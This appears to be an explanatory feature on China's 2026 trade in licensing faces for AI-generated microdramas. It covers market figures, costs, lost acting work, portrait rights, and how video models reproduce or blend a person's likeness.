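# Selling Faces for AI Entertainment in China

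## Microdramas and the reports of July 2026

In face licensing, people are paid to let others use their faces in AI-generated video. The trade developed in China in the spring of 2026 alongside a boom in microdramas, the short phone serials that producers now make with AI by the tens of thousands. Readers abroad learned of it mainly through "In China, people are renting out their faces to AI", a July 2026 article in Rest of World, a nonprofit publication that covers technology outside the West. Rest of World reported that online platforms were paying people $15 to $700 for the use of their faces in dramas and advertisements.

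Other outlets picked the story up within days. The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces* is the fullest retelling in English. It describes catalogues that producers search by age, gender and type, and covers two platforms, ActID in Shenzhen and New Claw in Chengdu. On 30 July alone, versions appeared in Russian (BFM.ru's *В Китае люди сдают в аренду изображения своих лиц для ИИ* (2026)), Hungarian (PCWPlus' *Kínában már bárki bérbe adhatja az arcát AI-sorozatokhoz*) and English (BRICS Business Magazine's *A Face for Hire* (2026)). Most of the retellings repeat Rest of World's figures that about 800 people have registered on ActID, about 300 of them are willing to license their image, and roughly ten faces have been licensed so far. Because the figures all come from Rest of World, the retellings don't independently confirm them.

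*Popularity of AI-Generated Short Dramas Sparks “Face Buying” Trend* (Spooky, 2026) described the trade in English on 26 June, on the website Oddity Central. This was before the July article in Rest of World, which MIA Market, an Italian trade fair for film and television, credits as the first report. A better check on the July article came in October, when Chinese journalists spoke to the sellers. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) draws on the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, the state broadcaster CCTV and an interview of its own, and does not rely on the July article.

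### The format and its audience

A microdrama is a vertical-format serial made for phones. Episodes typically last one to two minutes, according to the newsletter Tech Brew, and a series usually has dozens of them, sometimes hundreds. The German broadcaster DW says the staple plots are romance, family conflict, trouble at work, revenge, and lives richer than the viewer's own.

China's broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, said at a briefing on 17 September 2026 that more than 800 million people in the country watch microdramas (Chen, 2026, *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan*). A Beijing industry association put the number above 850 million in November, but it counted "cumulative users", which may include people who have stopped watching. Caixin Global (2025) reported that over 236 million people a month used Hongguo,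 the dominant microdrama app, which belongs to TikTok's parent company ByteDance.

Analysts disagree about who these viewers are. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), at the brokerage Guosen Securities, wrote in February that women over 30 make up 70% of the audience for ordinary microdramas. They put the audience for comic-style microdramas, a largely AI-made branch that began with animation, at more than 90% male. Two months later, the marketing-data firm ENDATA (2026) found that 51.1% of viewers of AI comic-style dramas were women, and that about three-quarters of all viewers were aged 25 to 44. The two firms may have sampled different platforms, or the audience may have changed as more lifelike titles came in.

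Most viewers in China pay nothing for microdramas. Producers and platforms there earn their money from traffic and advertising, whereas in some overseas markets viewers pay to unlock the later episodes, as WIPO's *How XR Is Changing Pre-Production and Post-Production of Micro-Dramas* explains. DataEye's *2025年微短剧行业数据报告*, an annual report by a Chinese firm that tracks the industry, values free microdramas at 53.3 billion yuan in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure. ByteDance is involved at nearly every stage of this business. Caixin Global (2026) lists its video model Seedance 2.0, its cloud service, its apps Hongguo and Douyin (the Chinese TikTok), and its advertising business. Income depends on traffic, and hardly anyone can predict which title will attract it, so a producer has good reason to make many cheap titles, each of which needs a cast.

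### How many titles, and how much AI

Chinese producers released about 128,000 microdramas in the first quarter of 2026, and more than 95% of them involved AI, according to the China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body. The regulator counted 430,000 in the first eight months, over 90% of them AI-generated, and Yicai Global's *China’s Micro-Drama Output Soars Past 2025 Total as AI Production Booms* (2026) gives the same total. Zhang (2026), in *China Focus*, a feature of the state news agency Xinhua, reports 490,000 for nine months, and Xu (2026), in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year*, reports nearly 550,000 for ten.

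The totals are consistent with one another. Officials and reporters describe them as 13, 15 and 17 times the output for all of 2025, and each ratio implies a 2025 total of about 33,000. By these totals, growth was steepest early in the year. Output averaged about 43,000 titles a month in the first quarter and has been around 60,000 a month since.

The number of titles is a poor guide to viewing, though. Xu cites a first-quarter figure from the same association that AI dramas had only 4% of "core plays", a term the commentary does not define. According to DataEye, there were about 50 times as many AI titles as live-action ones over the Spring Festival holiday in February, but the live-action titles drew 25 times as many plays. Zhang reported from a Beijing conference that Huang Qiang, a vice president of Kunlun Tech, counted only about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 titles. Most of the productions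 that might license a face will therefore reach few people and earn little.

Figures for AI's share of titles need careful reading, because some sources describe titles made with AI and others describe titles generated by it. The Next Web wrote that over 95% of first-quarter titles "used AI in production". MIA Market's wording is "with the support of AI models", and Lowy Institute's *Losing face?*, a comment from an Australian think tank, says the titles had AI "somewhere in their production". *AI is rewriting China’s filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn’t finished* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, describes the same share of titles as "AI-generated". The Ankler, a Hollywood newsletter, credits the magazine Caixin and writes "AI productions". An Australian ABC report, republished as *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), makes the strongest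 claim, that AI generated the actors, voices and scenes in more than 90% of the year's new titles.

A drama with human actors in front of an AI-generated palace has used AI, but its actors supply their own faces. A fully generated drama has no actors, so its producer must get faces elsewhere, though not necessarily by licensing them. Comic-style titles may have drawn characters, and a model can invent a lifelike face that belongs to nobody. One director told Rest of World that most AI dramas still use invented faces, according to The Next Web. The 95% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of titles whose producers might want to license a face, and the real share is far lower.

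### The $2.3 billion figure

A market figure of $2.3 billion also circulates with the story. It does not appear in the retellings by The Next Web or MIA Market, and no known source shows who calculated it or which year and market it covers.

The most likely source is a DataEye estimate, reported by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, that valued comic-style microdramas at 16.8 billion yuan in 2025. The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined* converts 120 billion yuan to $16.5 billion. At that rate, DataEye's figure comes to $2.31 billion, a good match, though it depends on the exchange rate. The Gansu provincial government's *AI redefines China's booming micro drama industry* converts 16.8 billion yuan to $2.44 billion, and at the rate in the July reports on face licensing it would be nearly $2.5 billion. If DataEye is the source, whoever converted the figure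 used an older rate.

The New York Times' *How A.I. Is Transforming China's Entertainment Industry* gives a larger figure for AI microdramas, over $3 billion in 2026, out of more than $14 billion for all microdramas, and cites Chinese state media. Futurism repeats the $3 billion but gives $16.5 billion for the whole industry. DataEye forecasts over 24 billion yuan for comic-style microdramas in 2026, or about $3.3 billion at the older exchange rate, so the $2.3 billion and $3 billion figures could come from the same data series, for successive years.

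The $14 billion and $16.5 billion figures differ at least partly because they cover different years. The industry passed 100 billion yuan in 2025, which Chambers' *Media & Entertainment 2026* (2026), a legal guide, converts to $14.7 billion. The higher figure is a forecast of 120 billion yuan for 2026.

| Estimate | Year | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 billion yuan ($2.44 billion) | 2025 | Comic-style microdramas | DataEye, via Gansu provincial government |
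| Over 24 billion yuan | 2026, forecast | Comic-style microdramas | DataEye, via Huanqiu |
| Over $3 billion | 2026 | AI microdramas | The New York Times |
| Over 100 billion yuan ($14.91 billion) | 2025 | All microdramas | The regulator, via Chen |
| Over 120 billion yuan ($16.5 billion) | 2026, forecast | All microdramas | The Next Web |

Other researchers get different results, and forecasts in this industry deserve wide margins of error. iiMedia Research's *2025-2026年中国AI漫剧行业趋势白皮书*, a white paper on AI comic-style dramas, puts animated microdramas at 18.98 billion yuan in 2025. At Peking University, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a study of the industry and its jobs, expected the whole market to reach 200 billion yuan in 2026, two-thirds above DataEye's forecast. DataEye notes that the 2025 total far exceeded earlier expectations of around 60 billion yuan.

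These figures estimate the value of the dramas, not of the trade in faces. A licence fee is a small part of that value, when a producer pays one at all. The only count of completed licences in the July reports is ActID's, of about ten faces. If each of the ten had appeared in a hundred episodes at ActID's top rate of 500 yuan an episode, the fees would total 500,000 yuan, or about $74,000.

### Likeness, portrait right and face licensing

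A likeness is the appearance by which people can recognise a particular person in a photograph or generated image. It need not be an exact copy. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled for an actress whom viewers had recognised in an AI-generated character, although the face differed from hers in places. According to We Are Resonate's *Are China’s Viral AI Microdramas Helping or Hurting Film?* (2026), the judge's test was whether the public recognises the face as a specific person's.

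China's Civil Code gives people a portrait right, which lets them control who makes, uses and publishes their recognisable image. Under the judge's test, an invented face that resembles nobody in particular is not covered by anyone's portrait right, so a producer pays nothing to license it.

Face licensing means granting the use of one's likeness in AI-generated content for a fee. Headlines describe people as "selling" or "renting out" their faces. "Seller" is a convenient word, but legally the person keeps the portrait right and grants only its use. Platforms such as ActID list faces and arrange licences, but people can also license their faces without a platform. For example, *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026) opens with a casting director who offered Dai Zongqi 500 yuan for a one-year licence.

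### Timeline, February to November 2026

- 12 February: The Guosen Securities analysts wrote that Seedance and a rival video model, Kling, had turned AI video from a toy into an industrial tool.
- March: ActID opened. Producers released about 50,000 new AI titles in the month, by a DataEye count that the World Internet Conference (2026) published. Late in the month several bloggers accused the makers of an AI series, *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, of copying their faces, as Cao (2026), in *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights*, recounts.
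- 24 April: The Irish broadcaster RTÉ carried the account of Christine Li, a model who recognised herself in that series and planned to sue.
- May: Face-licensing platforms emerged around this month, according to Sixth Tone, though ActID's launch in March was earlier.
- 24 June: The regulator published draft rules for microdramas. Oddity Central's article on "face buying" followed two days later.
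- July: Rest of World published its report, and the retellings spread by the end of the month.
- August: The regulator issued its measures on microdramas. Hongguo told creators to stop giving different characters near-identical AI faces, a notice that Lu (2026), in *China's short-drama platform begins to curb AI's 'one-face-fits-all' problem*, reported on 17 August.
- 17 September: At the briefing that produced the 430,000 figure, a regulator said that platforms must label AI dramas and respect authorisation for portraits and voices.
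- 12 to 15 October: Southern Metropolis Daily, CCTV and Sixth Tone reported that many sellers had earned little or nothing. Li (2026), in *Rent your face for AI dramas?*, added experts' warnings about privacy and image rights.
- 4 November: Cao Shumin, the head of the regulator, gave the ten-month total of nearly 550,000 titles. The next day an official of the agency summed up its policy as support for live-action dramas and regulation of AI ones.
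- 26 and 27 November: At a conference in Beijing, officials and executives discussed how few of the year's titles had found an audience.

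## How AI production cut costs and acting work

Much of the on-camera work that actors, extras and models lived on disappeared in the first months of 2026. ByteDance released a video model that was cheaper to use than a film crew, and within weeks its app Hongguo began withdrawing the guaranteed payments that had kept many live-action crews busy.

### Making a series with a crew and with a model

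Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster* describes a live-action shoot at Zhoutu Culture, a production company in Zhengzhou. In July, the director Li Jun had three days and about 200,000 yuan to film a series of around 100 minutes with a core crew of about 30, plus the cast. At the height of the boom, crews like hers routinely worked 14 to 16 hours a day. The budget for such a shoot covers actors, camera and lighting operators, costumes, make-up, sets and extras hired by the day. One extra in Zhengzhou earned 110 yuan for a morning of waiting and a few seconds on screen as a guard.

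A year earlier, Li said, a comparable series cost about 300,000 yuan and took seven or eight days. Part of the saving came from AI. In the opening scene, the hero falls from the sky, which would once have required at least half a day of wire work. Li had the actor lie face down on a stone table in front of a small green screen, and AI added the clouds. The shot took under 30 minutes and, by her estimate, saved about 10,000 yuan. Around ten stunt and effects jobs disappeared as the company cut such scenes or moved them to AI.

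A fully generated series needs no set. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* describes the process at Qidian Interactive in the eastern city of Wuxi. Software drafts an outline from trending topics, and after a team leader checks it, the software drafts dialogue and storyboards. One group then builds the characters and settings, another generates the footage, and a third edits it, with one or two people at each stage. To make a character resemble a real person, a producer can supply that person's photograph during character design.

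Producers generate footage instead of shooting it, which involves a lot of repetition. Huang, who works for a production company in Shanghai, generates the same shot three to five times before she gets a usable one, because a leather sofa may turn into a fabric one between shots. Workers call this "drawing cards". Even so, by June Qidian was producing four or five series a day, each with 30 to 44 episodes. Producers pay the small team and the owner of the video model. They pay a performer only if they choose to license a face.

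### Why the cost estimates differ

Most reports agree that AI dramas are cheaper to make than live-action ones, but they differ on how much cheaper. *Micro-dramas reshape China's film economy* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Fang Liqi, a producer whose company makes both kinds, who put the cost of a modern drama at 300,000 to 400,000 yuan in live action and just over 100,000 with AI. *AI generated over 95% of China's new microdramas in Q1 2026* (Bong, 2026), a report for CNA, quotes a producer in Beijing who gave a similar AI figure of 100,000 yuan. Caixin's *China’s Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026) puts the cost of an AI drama at about 10% of a live-action one, and the production time at under five days instead of 15 to 30.

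The lowest figure is 15,000 yuan. A production firm told CNN reporters McCarthy and Jiang that five people could make a 120-minute series of ordinary quality for that amount in about a week (*Quiet on set. How AI transformed China's microdrama scene*).

The table converts the estimates to yuan per minute of finished drama, at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The conversions use an assumed length of 90 seconds an episode for sources that give only a price per episode or a number of episodes, and 100 minutes a series for those that give only a price per series.

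| Source | Live action, yuan a minute | AI, yuan a minute | AI cost as a share of live action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, in The World of Chinese | 5,600–6,700 | 2,200 or more | 33–40% |
| Cao, in China Daily | 33,000 | 3,300 | 10% |
| Zhao, in China Daily (modern dramas) | 3,000–4,000 | Just over 1,000 | 25–35% |
| Bong, for CNA | 3,000–5,000 | 1,000 | 20–33% |
| Caixin | Not given | Not given | About 10% |
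| The New York Times | Not given | About 200 | Not given |
| McCarthy and Jiang, for CNN | Not given | 125 | Under 10% |
| Sixth Tone (Li Jun's series) | 2,000 | Not given | Not given |

Falling prices account for some of the spread. Tan Chen, a student who runs an AI production start-up in Jinan, told McCarthy and Jiang that clients paid 1,000 yuan a minute when his team began this work in April. Within months he was handling projects for as little as 150 yuan a minute, as more competitors and middlemen entered the market. At those rates, a 100-minute series would cost 100,000 yuan or 15,000 yuan, which covers most of the range between Bong's figure and CNN's.

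Costs also depend on quality. Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video model, costs around 1 yuan per second of footage, according to Sixth Tone, so generating 120 minutes once costs about 7,200 yuan. With Huang's three to five attempts per shot, the bill would be 21,600 to 36,000 yuan, more than the entire 15,000-yuan budget. A producer on that budget has to keep nearly everything the model generates. That may be possible, since people in the industry put the usable share of footage above 90% in an article that the World Internet Conference republished. But the director Wang Ze told Bong that hiding the seams in AI footage can mean "doubling the compute".

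The live-action estimates are based on very different productions. Cao gives 50,000 yuan an episode, or 3 million yuan for a 60-episode series, at least five times Tang's figure for the same length. Some series do cost that much, since Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, reports that budgets above a million yuan no longer surprise anyone in the business. But a 90% saving on an expensive series doesn't imply the same saving on a cheap one. Fang's saving of roughly two-thirds is probably closer to the ordinary case, because he makes both kinds and compared similar productions.

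AI may not save money on some stories. Zhoutu can film a family-conflict drama with real actors for under 50,000 yuan, about half of Fang's price for an AI modern drama. Zhoutu's founder, Wang Huan, thinks AI has an advantage in fantasy scenes but not in village quarrels.

### Seedance 2.0 and Hongguo's guarantees

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that the model came first at turning a still image into video with synchronised sound in preliminary rankings from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It had an Elo rating of 1,182, against 1,168 for Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, which means it would win about 52% of direct comparisons between the two. HappyHorse led the other three categories, so producers had more than one capable model to choose from. ByteDance acknowledged that Seedance 2.0 had weaknesses in fine detail and in keeping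 several subjects consistent.

A Seedance-generated clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt set off an early dispute over likenesses, leading six Hollywood studios to demand that ByteDance stop training its models on copyrighted material. ByteDance has since restricted the use of real people's faces in Seedance, according to The New York Times.

Seedance arrived just as funding for live-action series was shrinking. Hongguo had financed much of the boom through guarantees, under which a platform pays the producer a fixed sum for an approved project, no matter how many people watch it. Fang told Zhao that before 2026 some platforms guaranteed 300,000 to 500,000 yuan or more. Some companies won these projects and passed the work to cheaper subcontractors.

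Soon after Seedance's release, Hongguo began withdrawing guarantees from many small and midsize live-action projects. In *Actor faces job loss risk due to AI short film trend*, a Vietnamese article based on Chinese reports, Dương says that Hongguo switched to revenue sharing without a minimum or became more selective about what it bought. People in the industry said orders for live-action series had halved.

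Guarantees survived in some form. In September Tang reported that Hongguo's "A Thousand Micro-Dramas Plan" guaranteed around 100,000 yuan for an AI title and 300,000 for a live-action one. Producers could still earn a higher return on their spending from AI, although the larger live-action guarantee seems to favour actors. A live-action series made for 200,000 yuan, like Li Jun's, would leave 100,000 yuan. An AI series made for 20,000 would leave 80,000, if Hongguo accepted one that cheap. A fixed payment also gives producers a reason to hold down wages. Yang, an actress who became a producer in March, told Tang that her company budgets 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for the entire cast of a guaranteed project, including extras.

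Hongguo put money back into live action within months. Shen's *After a flood of AI-generated dramas* reports that the company offered up to 1.5 million yuan for top titles at a conference. A company representative said there that guarantees for live-action series would exceed 1.5 billion yuan in 2026, and that the average guarantee per title would rise about 60%. According to Sixth Tone, Hongguo had made the pledge by May. At 300,000 yuan each, 1.5 billion yuan would pay for 5,000 series.

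Live-action output recovered somewhat in the second quarter, partly because producers revived shelved projects. AI still accounted for 64% of releases, according to industry data cited by Sixth Tone. That share must cover a narrower set of titles than the regulator's eight-month count, because the count includes too few live-action titles to make up the other 36% of a quarter's releases.

### Acting work in Hengdian

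Hengdian, a town of just over 200,000 people in Zhejiang province, is China's largest film and television production base. Crews shot 4,016 microdramas there in 2025, according to Xinmin Weekly. Wang (2026) returned for the magazine in the summer of 2026 and found far fewer crews than a year earlier, and perhaps fewer than in 2023 (*AI“入侵”短剧，横店准备好了吗？*).

In November 2023, leads in several microdramas earned about 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day. By 2025 one big production paid its leads 70,000, though few actors earned close to that. Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) reports that Cheng Qiao, who played leading and supporting roles in Hengdian during the boom, earned 800 to 1,500 yuan a day. Actors who stayed in Hengdian in 2026 told McCarthy and Jiang about offers of 300 yuan a day for leading roles that would once have paid thousands.

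Performers' accounts show how quickly acting work declined. Junlin, a 24-year-old who uses a stage name, filmed about 25 days a month in the spring but only seven days in June. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) reports that Luo Xinyuan, 21, came to Hengdian to act in microdramas but since May has played a martial-arts heroine for tourists at its studios, working nearly 13 hours a day in high season. Liu Yuzhan, who used to book four roles a month, now delivers food. The CNN and ABC reports both include his story, so it counts as one case.

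Xu Peng's account links the loss of work to AI most directly. He made nearly ten microdramas between July 2025 and the Spring Festival, and a company had two more planned for him. Xinmin Weekly reports that by March the company had laid off staff, cancelled more than half of its live-action projects and switched several scripts to AI. Xu went home to Shandong province, where he sells vegetables at local markets.

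Reporters seek out people whose lives have changed, so such accounts can't establish how many others lost work. The available measurements point the same way but disagree on the size of the fall:

- The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that live-action shoots fell 67% in a year. Bookings of background actors at Hengdian World Studios fell 37%, and lesser-known actors' fees fell 40% on average. The article doesn't make clear who compiled these figures.
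- CCTV, which Chen cites, reported that by July pay had fallen by over 50% for leads and over 80% for mid-tier actors. Extras' daily wages had dropped below 100 yuan.
- A survey by the trade outlet Ebrun, which Bong cites, found that more than 60% of live-action microdrama crews had stopped work after the Spring Festival.
- Zhoutu's full-time staff fell from more than 500 at its 2025 peak to around 200, and its output from as many as 200 series a month to about 30, according to Sixth Tone.

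Only the Zhoutu figure counts jobs, and it covers one company. No official count of the jobs lost in 2026 is known. Zhang and colleagues at Peking University estimate that there were about 690,000 direct jobs and 1.34 million indirect ones in 2025. They put direct labour at 36.85 million working days, or only about 53 days per worker. Much of this work was evidently casual even during the boom, so a downturn would show up mostly as fewer days on set rather than dismissals.

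AI was one of several causes. Ebrun called it "the last straw", on top of a glut of titles and the end of platform subsidies. The economist Song Qinghui told The Standard that the whole film and television industry was shrinking, and pointed to a 51% fall in first-quarter box office revenue. Seedance's release and Hongguo's cuts came too close together for the 2026 figures to separate their effects. The second-quarter recovery, after platforms promised new money, suggests that funding also mattered. But by CCTV's figures, pay was still far below its old level in July.

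### From lost roles to licensed faces

China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) reported in October that AI performers were also moving into commercials, another source of work for actors and models. Li Xiaolong, a young actor in Shanghai, said that even day jobs that once paid over 1,000 yuan had become hard to get.

The face-licensing platform New Claw grew out of the same losses. It was a production house until AI wrecked that business, according to The Next Web, citing Rest of World. Its operations lead, Long Lyu, said that traditional drama production had declined, advertising budgets had shrunk and even luxury brands were shifting to AI. Zhoutu opened a 50-person AI studio under similar pressure, while New Claw began licensing people's photographs. Lyu said this at least gives people a way to earn, though his company also needs them to sign up.

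Performers weigh offers to license their faces according to how much acting work they still expect. A Shanghai casting agent told Tang that established actors should be careful, since the more they license, the fewer real roles they will get. The agent said unknowns should "sell first, earn first". Xing, a newcomer who works as an extra in Hengdian, found the idea tempting but feared giving away her face before audiences had ever seen her act. Yin Jiaxuan, who has turned increasingly to tourist attractions as film roles have grown scarcer, said he would consider it (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*). A casting director offered Dai Zongqi 500 yuan for a year's use of her face, which is less than Cheng Qiao used to earn in a day.

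The Standard quotes Wu Weibin, a microdrama actor, as saying that some crews now cast only actors who sign over their portrait rights, so even a live-action role can require a face licence.

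## How photographs of a face become a character on screen

A producer who licenses a face gets photographs, and the seller never has to be filmed. The producer gives the photographs to an image or video model as reference images, so that the generated character resembles the person in them. Most of the work after that is keeping the face the same from one shot to the next.

### From photographs to a character sheet

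Li reports that applicants upload close-ups of the face from the front and side, and full-body photographs from the front, side and back. Production teams build their characters from the same angles. According to 市象 (2026), in *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, teams usually choose one still image as a "visual anchor" and then make or upload a "three-view" sheet showing the character from the front, side and back. The video model works from that sheet. Without it, the model has only a written description, which fits many faces, and the character's features can shift within seconds.

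Teams that invent a face go through more steps than teams that license one. In China National Radio's *AI短剧刷来刷去都是同一张脸* (2026), Yang Ming, who runs an AI video production team in Fujian province, said his team takes the character's age, occupation and temperament from the script. The team decides on a face shape, features and hairstyle, generates several versions and picks one. It then tests the face in different scenes and from different angles, which can take hours for a main character. Li Tianlong, who heads a media company in Zhengzhou, said a careful team may generate 30 images to keep one. Teams that license a face skip much of the design work but still have to test the face.

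Studios can reuse finished characters. At Qidian Interactive, the studio in Wuxi, Sixth Tone saw a digital library of characters, locations, props and lighting setups that staff can use in later productions. A character made from a seller's photographs could stay in such a library long after the series is finished.

### Generating the shots

The team next divides the script into shots and writes a prompt for each. One prompt at Qidian specified a three-second medium shot with a 35mm lens, in which a character roars and lunges for a pocket watch. The team gives the model the prompt and the reference files. Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0* documentation lists limits of nine images, three video clips and three audio files for ByteDance's model. Adobe's software limits the total to 12 files, according to *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026). Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July, accepts up to 50 files,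 according to *Seedance 2.5 が提供開始*, a blog post by Atlas Cloud, which sells access to the model. Higher limits let teams include more angles of each face and more characters in a scene.

Even the best models follow their references imperfectly. ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives the model 3.03 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how closely its output matches the reference material. That was the highest score in the comparison, though it is near the midpoint of the scale.

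The typical failure is a change in the character's face, which producers call "identity drift". Ziming, a producer who spoke to 市象, showed the outlet footage in which his male lead looked like the film star Xiao Zhan for several shots, although the prompts and the character sheet were in order. Drift is most likely when a character turns, the light changes or a hand covers the face. No sheet covers every angle and expression, so the model has to fill in the rest. It may do so from patterns in its training data, where famous actors appear often. Ziming thinks it looks up film images that match the prompt, but this is less likely because video models don't normally search for pictures while they run. ByteDance's prompting guide lists mid-video face changes as a typical fault and attributes them to mixed-up reference images and faces that take up too little of the picture.

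Staff check each clip by eye and regenerate the bad ones. The production platform warns Ziming's team if even one frame resembles a celebrity. Platform staff then identify the frame and the star, and ask whether the team has the rights. Producers may need to show a licence at this stage because ByteDance restricts the use of real faces in Seedance.

### How embeddings measure and steer a face

Researchers measure drift with face embeddings. A face embedding is a list of numbers, computed from a face image, that lies close to the lists computed from other images of the same person. The software that produces it is a neural network such as ArcFace, whose developers trained it to tell people apart. To compare two embeddings, a and b, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

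cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value of 0 means they are at right angles, which is roughly what one expects for two unrelated people.

*Slot-ID* (2026) describes a method that takes a person's appearance from a short video. The paper scores likeness by comparing the reference face with the face in each generated frame and averaging the results. An average can hide a short stretch where the likeness fails. Suppose a clip of 100 frames, about four seconds, scores 0.7 for the first 80 frames and 0.1 for the last 20. Its average of 0.58 suggests a mediocre likeness throughout, but viewers would see a good likeness followed by nearly a second of a different face.

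Video models do not fully preserve a person's face in published tests. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 600 scenes in which the face was small. The larger version of Wan 2.2, an open video model from Alibaba, scored 0.578 for facial similarity. The researchers, some of whom work at Alibaba, then trained it further with a reward for keeping the face, and the score rose to 0.694. They compared each generated frame with every frame of a real video of the person, because comparison with a single photograph encourages a model to copy that photograph's expression. Close-ups should score higher, because small faces are harder to preserve.

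Embeddings can also guide the generation itself. Most current video models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a clip remains. During training, the developers mix noise, ε, into a real clip, x₀:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls towards zero as the noise increases, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Developers condition the model on a face by giving the network an embedding of that face alongside the noisy clip and the text prompt, so the network learns how its predictions should differ from face to face. When a producer later supplies a new face, its embedding shifts every step of the noise removal towards that person's likeness.

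Some methods feed in the picture itself instead of an embedding. *Stand-In* (2025) describes a model that processes the reference image alongside the video, so that the video can use the image's features. The method added only about 1% more parameters and needed only 2,000 training pairs. A picture can also carry details that a recognition network learns to ignore, such as hairstyle.

Shen and colleagues propose that faces still drift because a model trains on noisy versions of real footage but, in use, has to build on its own earlier output. Small errors accumulate, and the face shifts towards an "average face".

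Newer methods give the model more evidence of what the person looks like. *AnyID* (2026) combines one primary reference with several supporting pictures or videos. *ARGUS* (2026) uses several views of a face and includes tests on sharply turned and partly hidden faces, where Ziming sees drift. This helps explain why platforms ask sellers for so many angles. Better preparation also helps. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Training-Free Prompt, Image, and Guidance Enhancement* (2025) describes a method that improves the prompt, the reference picture and the guidance during generation, without new training. The method won an international competition for this task in 2025.

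### Reference images and fine-tuning

Using a reference image leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. If the producer removes the picture, the next clip no longer resembles the seller. Fine-tuning instead continues the model's training on pictures of one person until it can produce that person on request. DreamBooth, an early method, adjusts the model's original weights. LoRA leaves them alone and trains a small additional set, which the user can save as a separate file. With either method, anyone who has the resulting weights can generate the person without the photographs.

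Producers have little need for fine-tuning when a model accepts reference images. Fine-tuning requires separate training for each person, which Shen and colleagues consider a serious practical limitation. Using reference images is also less permanent for sellers, because deleting a photograph is far easier than removing a face from a trained model. It still carries a risk, because copies of the photographs and character sheets may remain, and whoever holds them could train a model on them later.

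People who find their faces in AI dramas usually can't tell which method the makers used. Beijing Daily's *AI短剧何以“一张脸演百剧”？* (2026) describes the case of Qihai, a commercial model who accused the makers of *The Peach Blossom Hairpin* of using her likeness. In June she noticed faces like hers, with matching moles, in advertisements for AI dramas on several platforms. She suspects that the makers trained an AI model on her portraits and that this caused China's main AI models to permanently absorb her face. The resemblance alone doesn't prove this. Fine-tuning a private copy of a model would not change other companies' models. The faces in the advertisements could also have come from copied reference images, blended faces, or an AI company training on pictures she had published online.

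### Face swapping, generation from a reference and face blending

Face swapping needs existing footage. Jiang (2026) explains in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns* that the software lines up landmarks on the two faces, adjusts for the pose, and renders the new face over the head in the footage. The body, movement and set stay the same, so somebody still has to perform the scene. Generating video from a reference image doesn't require a performance, because the model creates the whole shot. Some software can do both. *Stand-In*, for example, lists face swapping among its uses.

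Face blending produces a new face from the combined features of two or more people. An encoder turns each face into an embedding, the user chooses how much weight to give each one, and an image model draws a face from the mixture:

b = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1.

*Illustration.* Take two people whose embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, and mix them 0.7 to 0.3.

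- The blend is b = 0.7e₁ + 0.3e₂.
- Its length is √(0.7² + 0.3²) = √0.58 ≈ 0.76.
- Its cosine similarity to the first person is 0.7 / 0.76 ≈ 0.92.
- Its cosine similarity to the second person is 0.3 / 0.76 ≈ 0.39.

The person with the larger share would probably still be recognisable, but viewers might not notice the other one. An equal blend of three unrelated people would have a similarity of about 0.58 to each. Wan 2.2 got almost the same score on small faces when it was supposed to reproduce one person, so a score of that size can't show whether a face is a blend or a poor copy. The picture would also differ somewhat from the calculated mixture, because image models don't follow embeddings exactly.

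This makes blending attractive to people who want to use a celebrity's looks without permission. Yang Jinwei, who heads a department for detecting AI fakes at the Beijing company RealAI, told the media that some creators keep enough resemblance for viewers to recognise the star but change details to get past tools that compare images with original photographs. The actor Peng Yuchang's studio alleged in November that creators had blended his features into AI content. Investigators can look for a single source picture behind a face swap, but a blend may have several, none of which matches the result.

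### When a producer needs a real face

A producer who wants viewers to recognise a particular person has to use that person's face. The actress Qi Wei licensed her image for an AI-animated drama in August, and Joey Wang, who retired from acting in 2004, licensed her looks from her 20s and 30s to a video game company, as Tang reports. Zheng, the head of AI production at a film and television company, told CCTV that companies mainly want celebrities and microdrama influencers, according to Sixth Tone. If viewers wouldn't know the person, the producer can use either a real face or an invented one.

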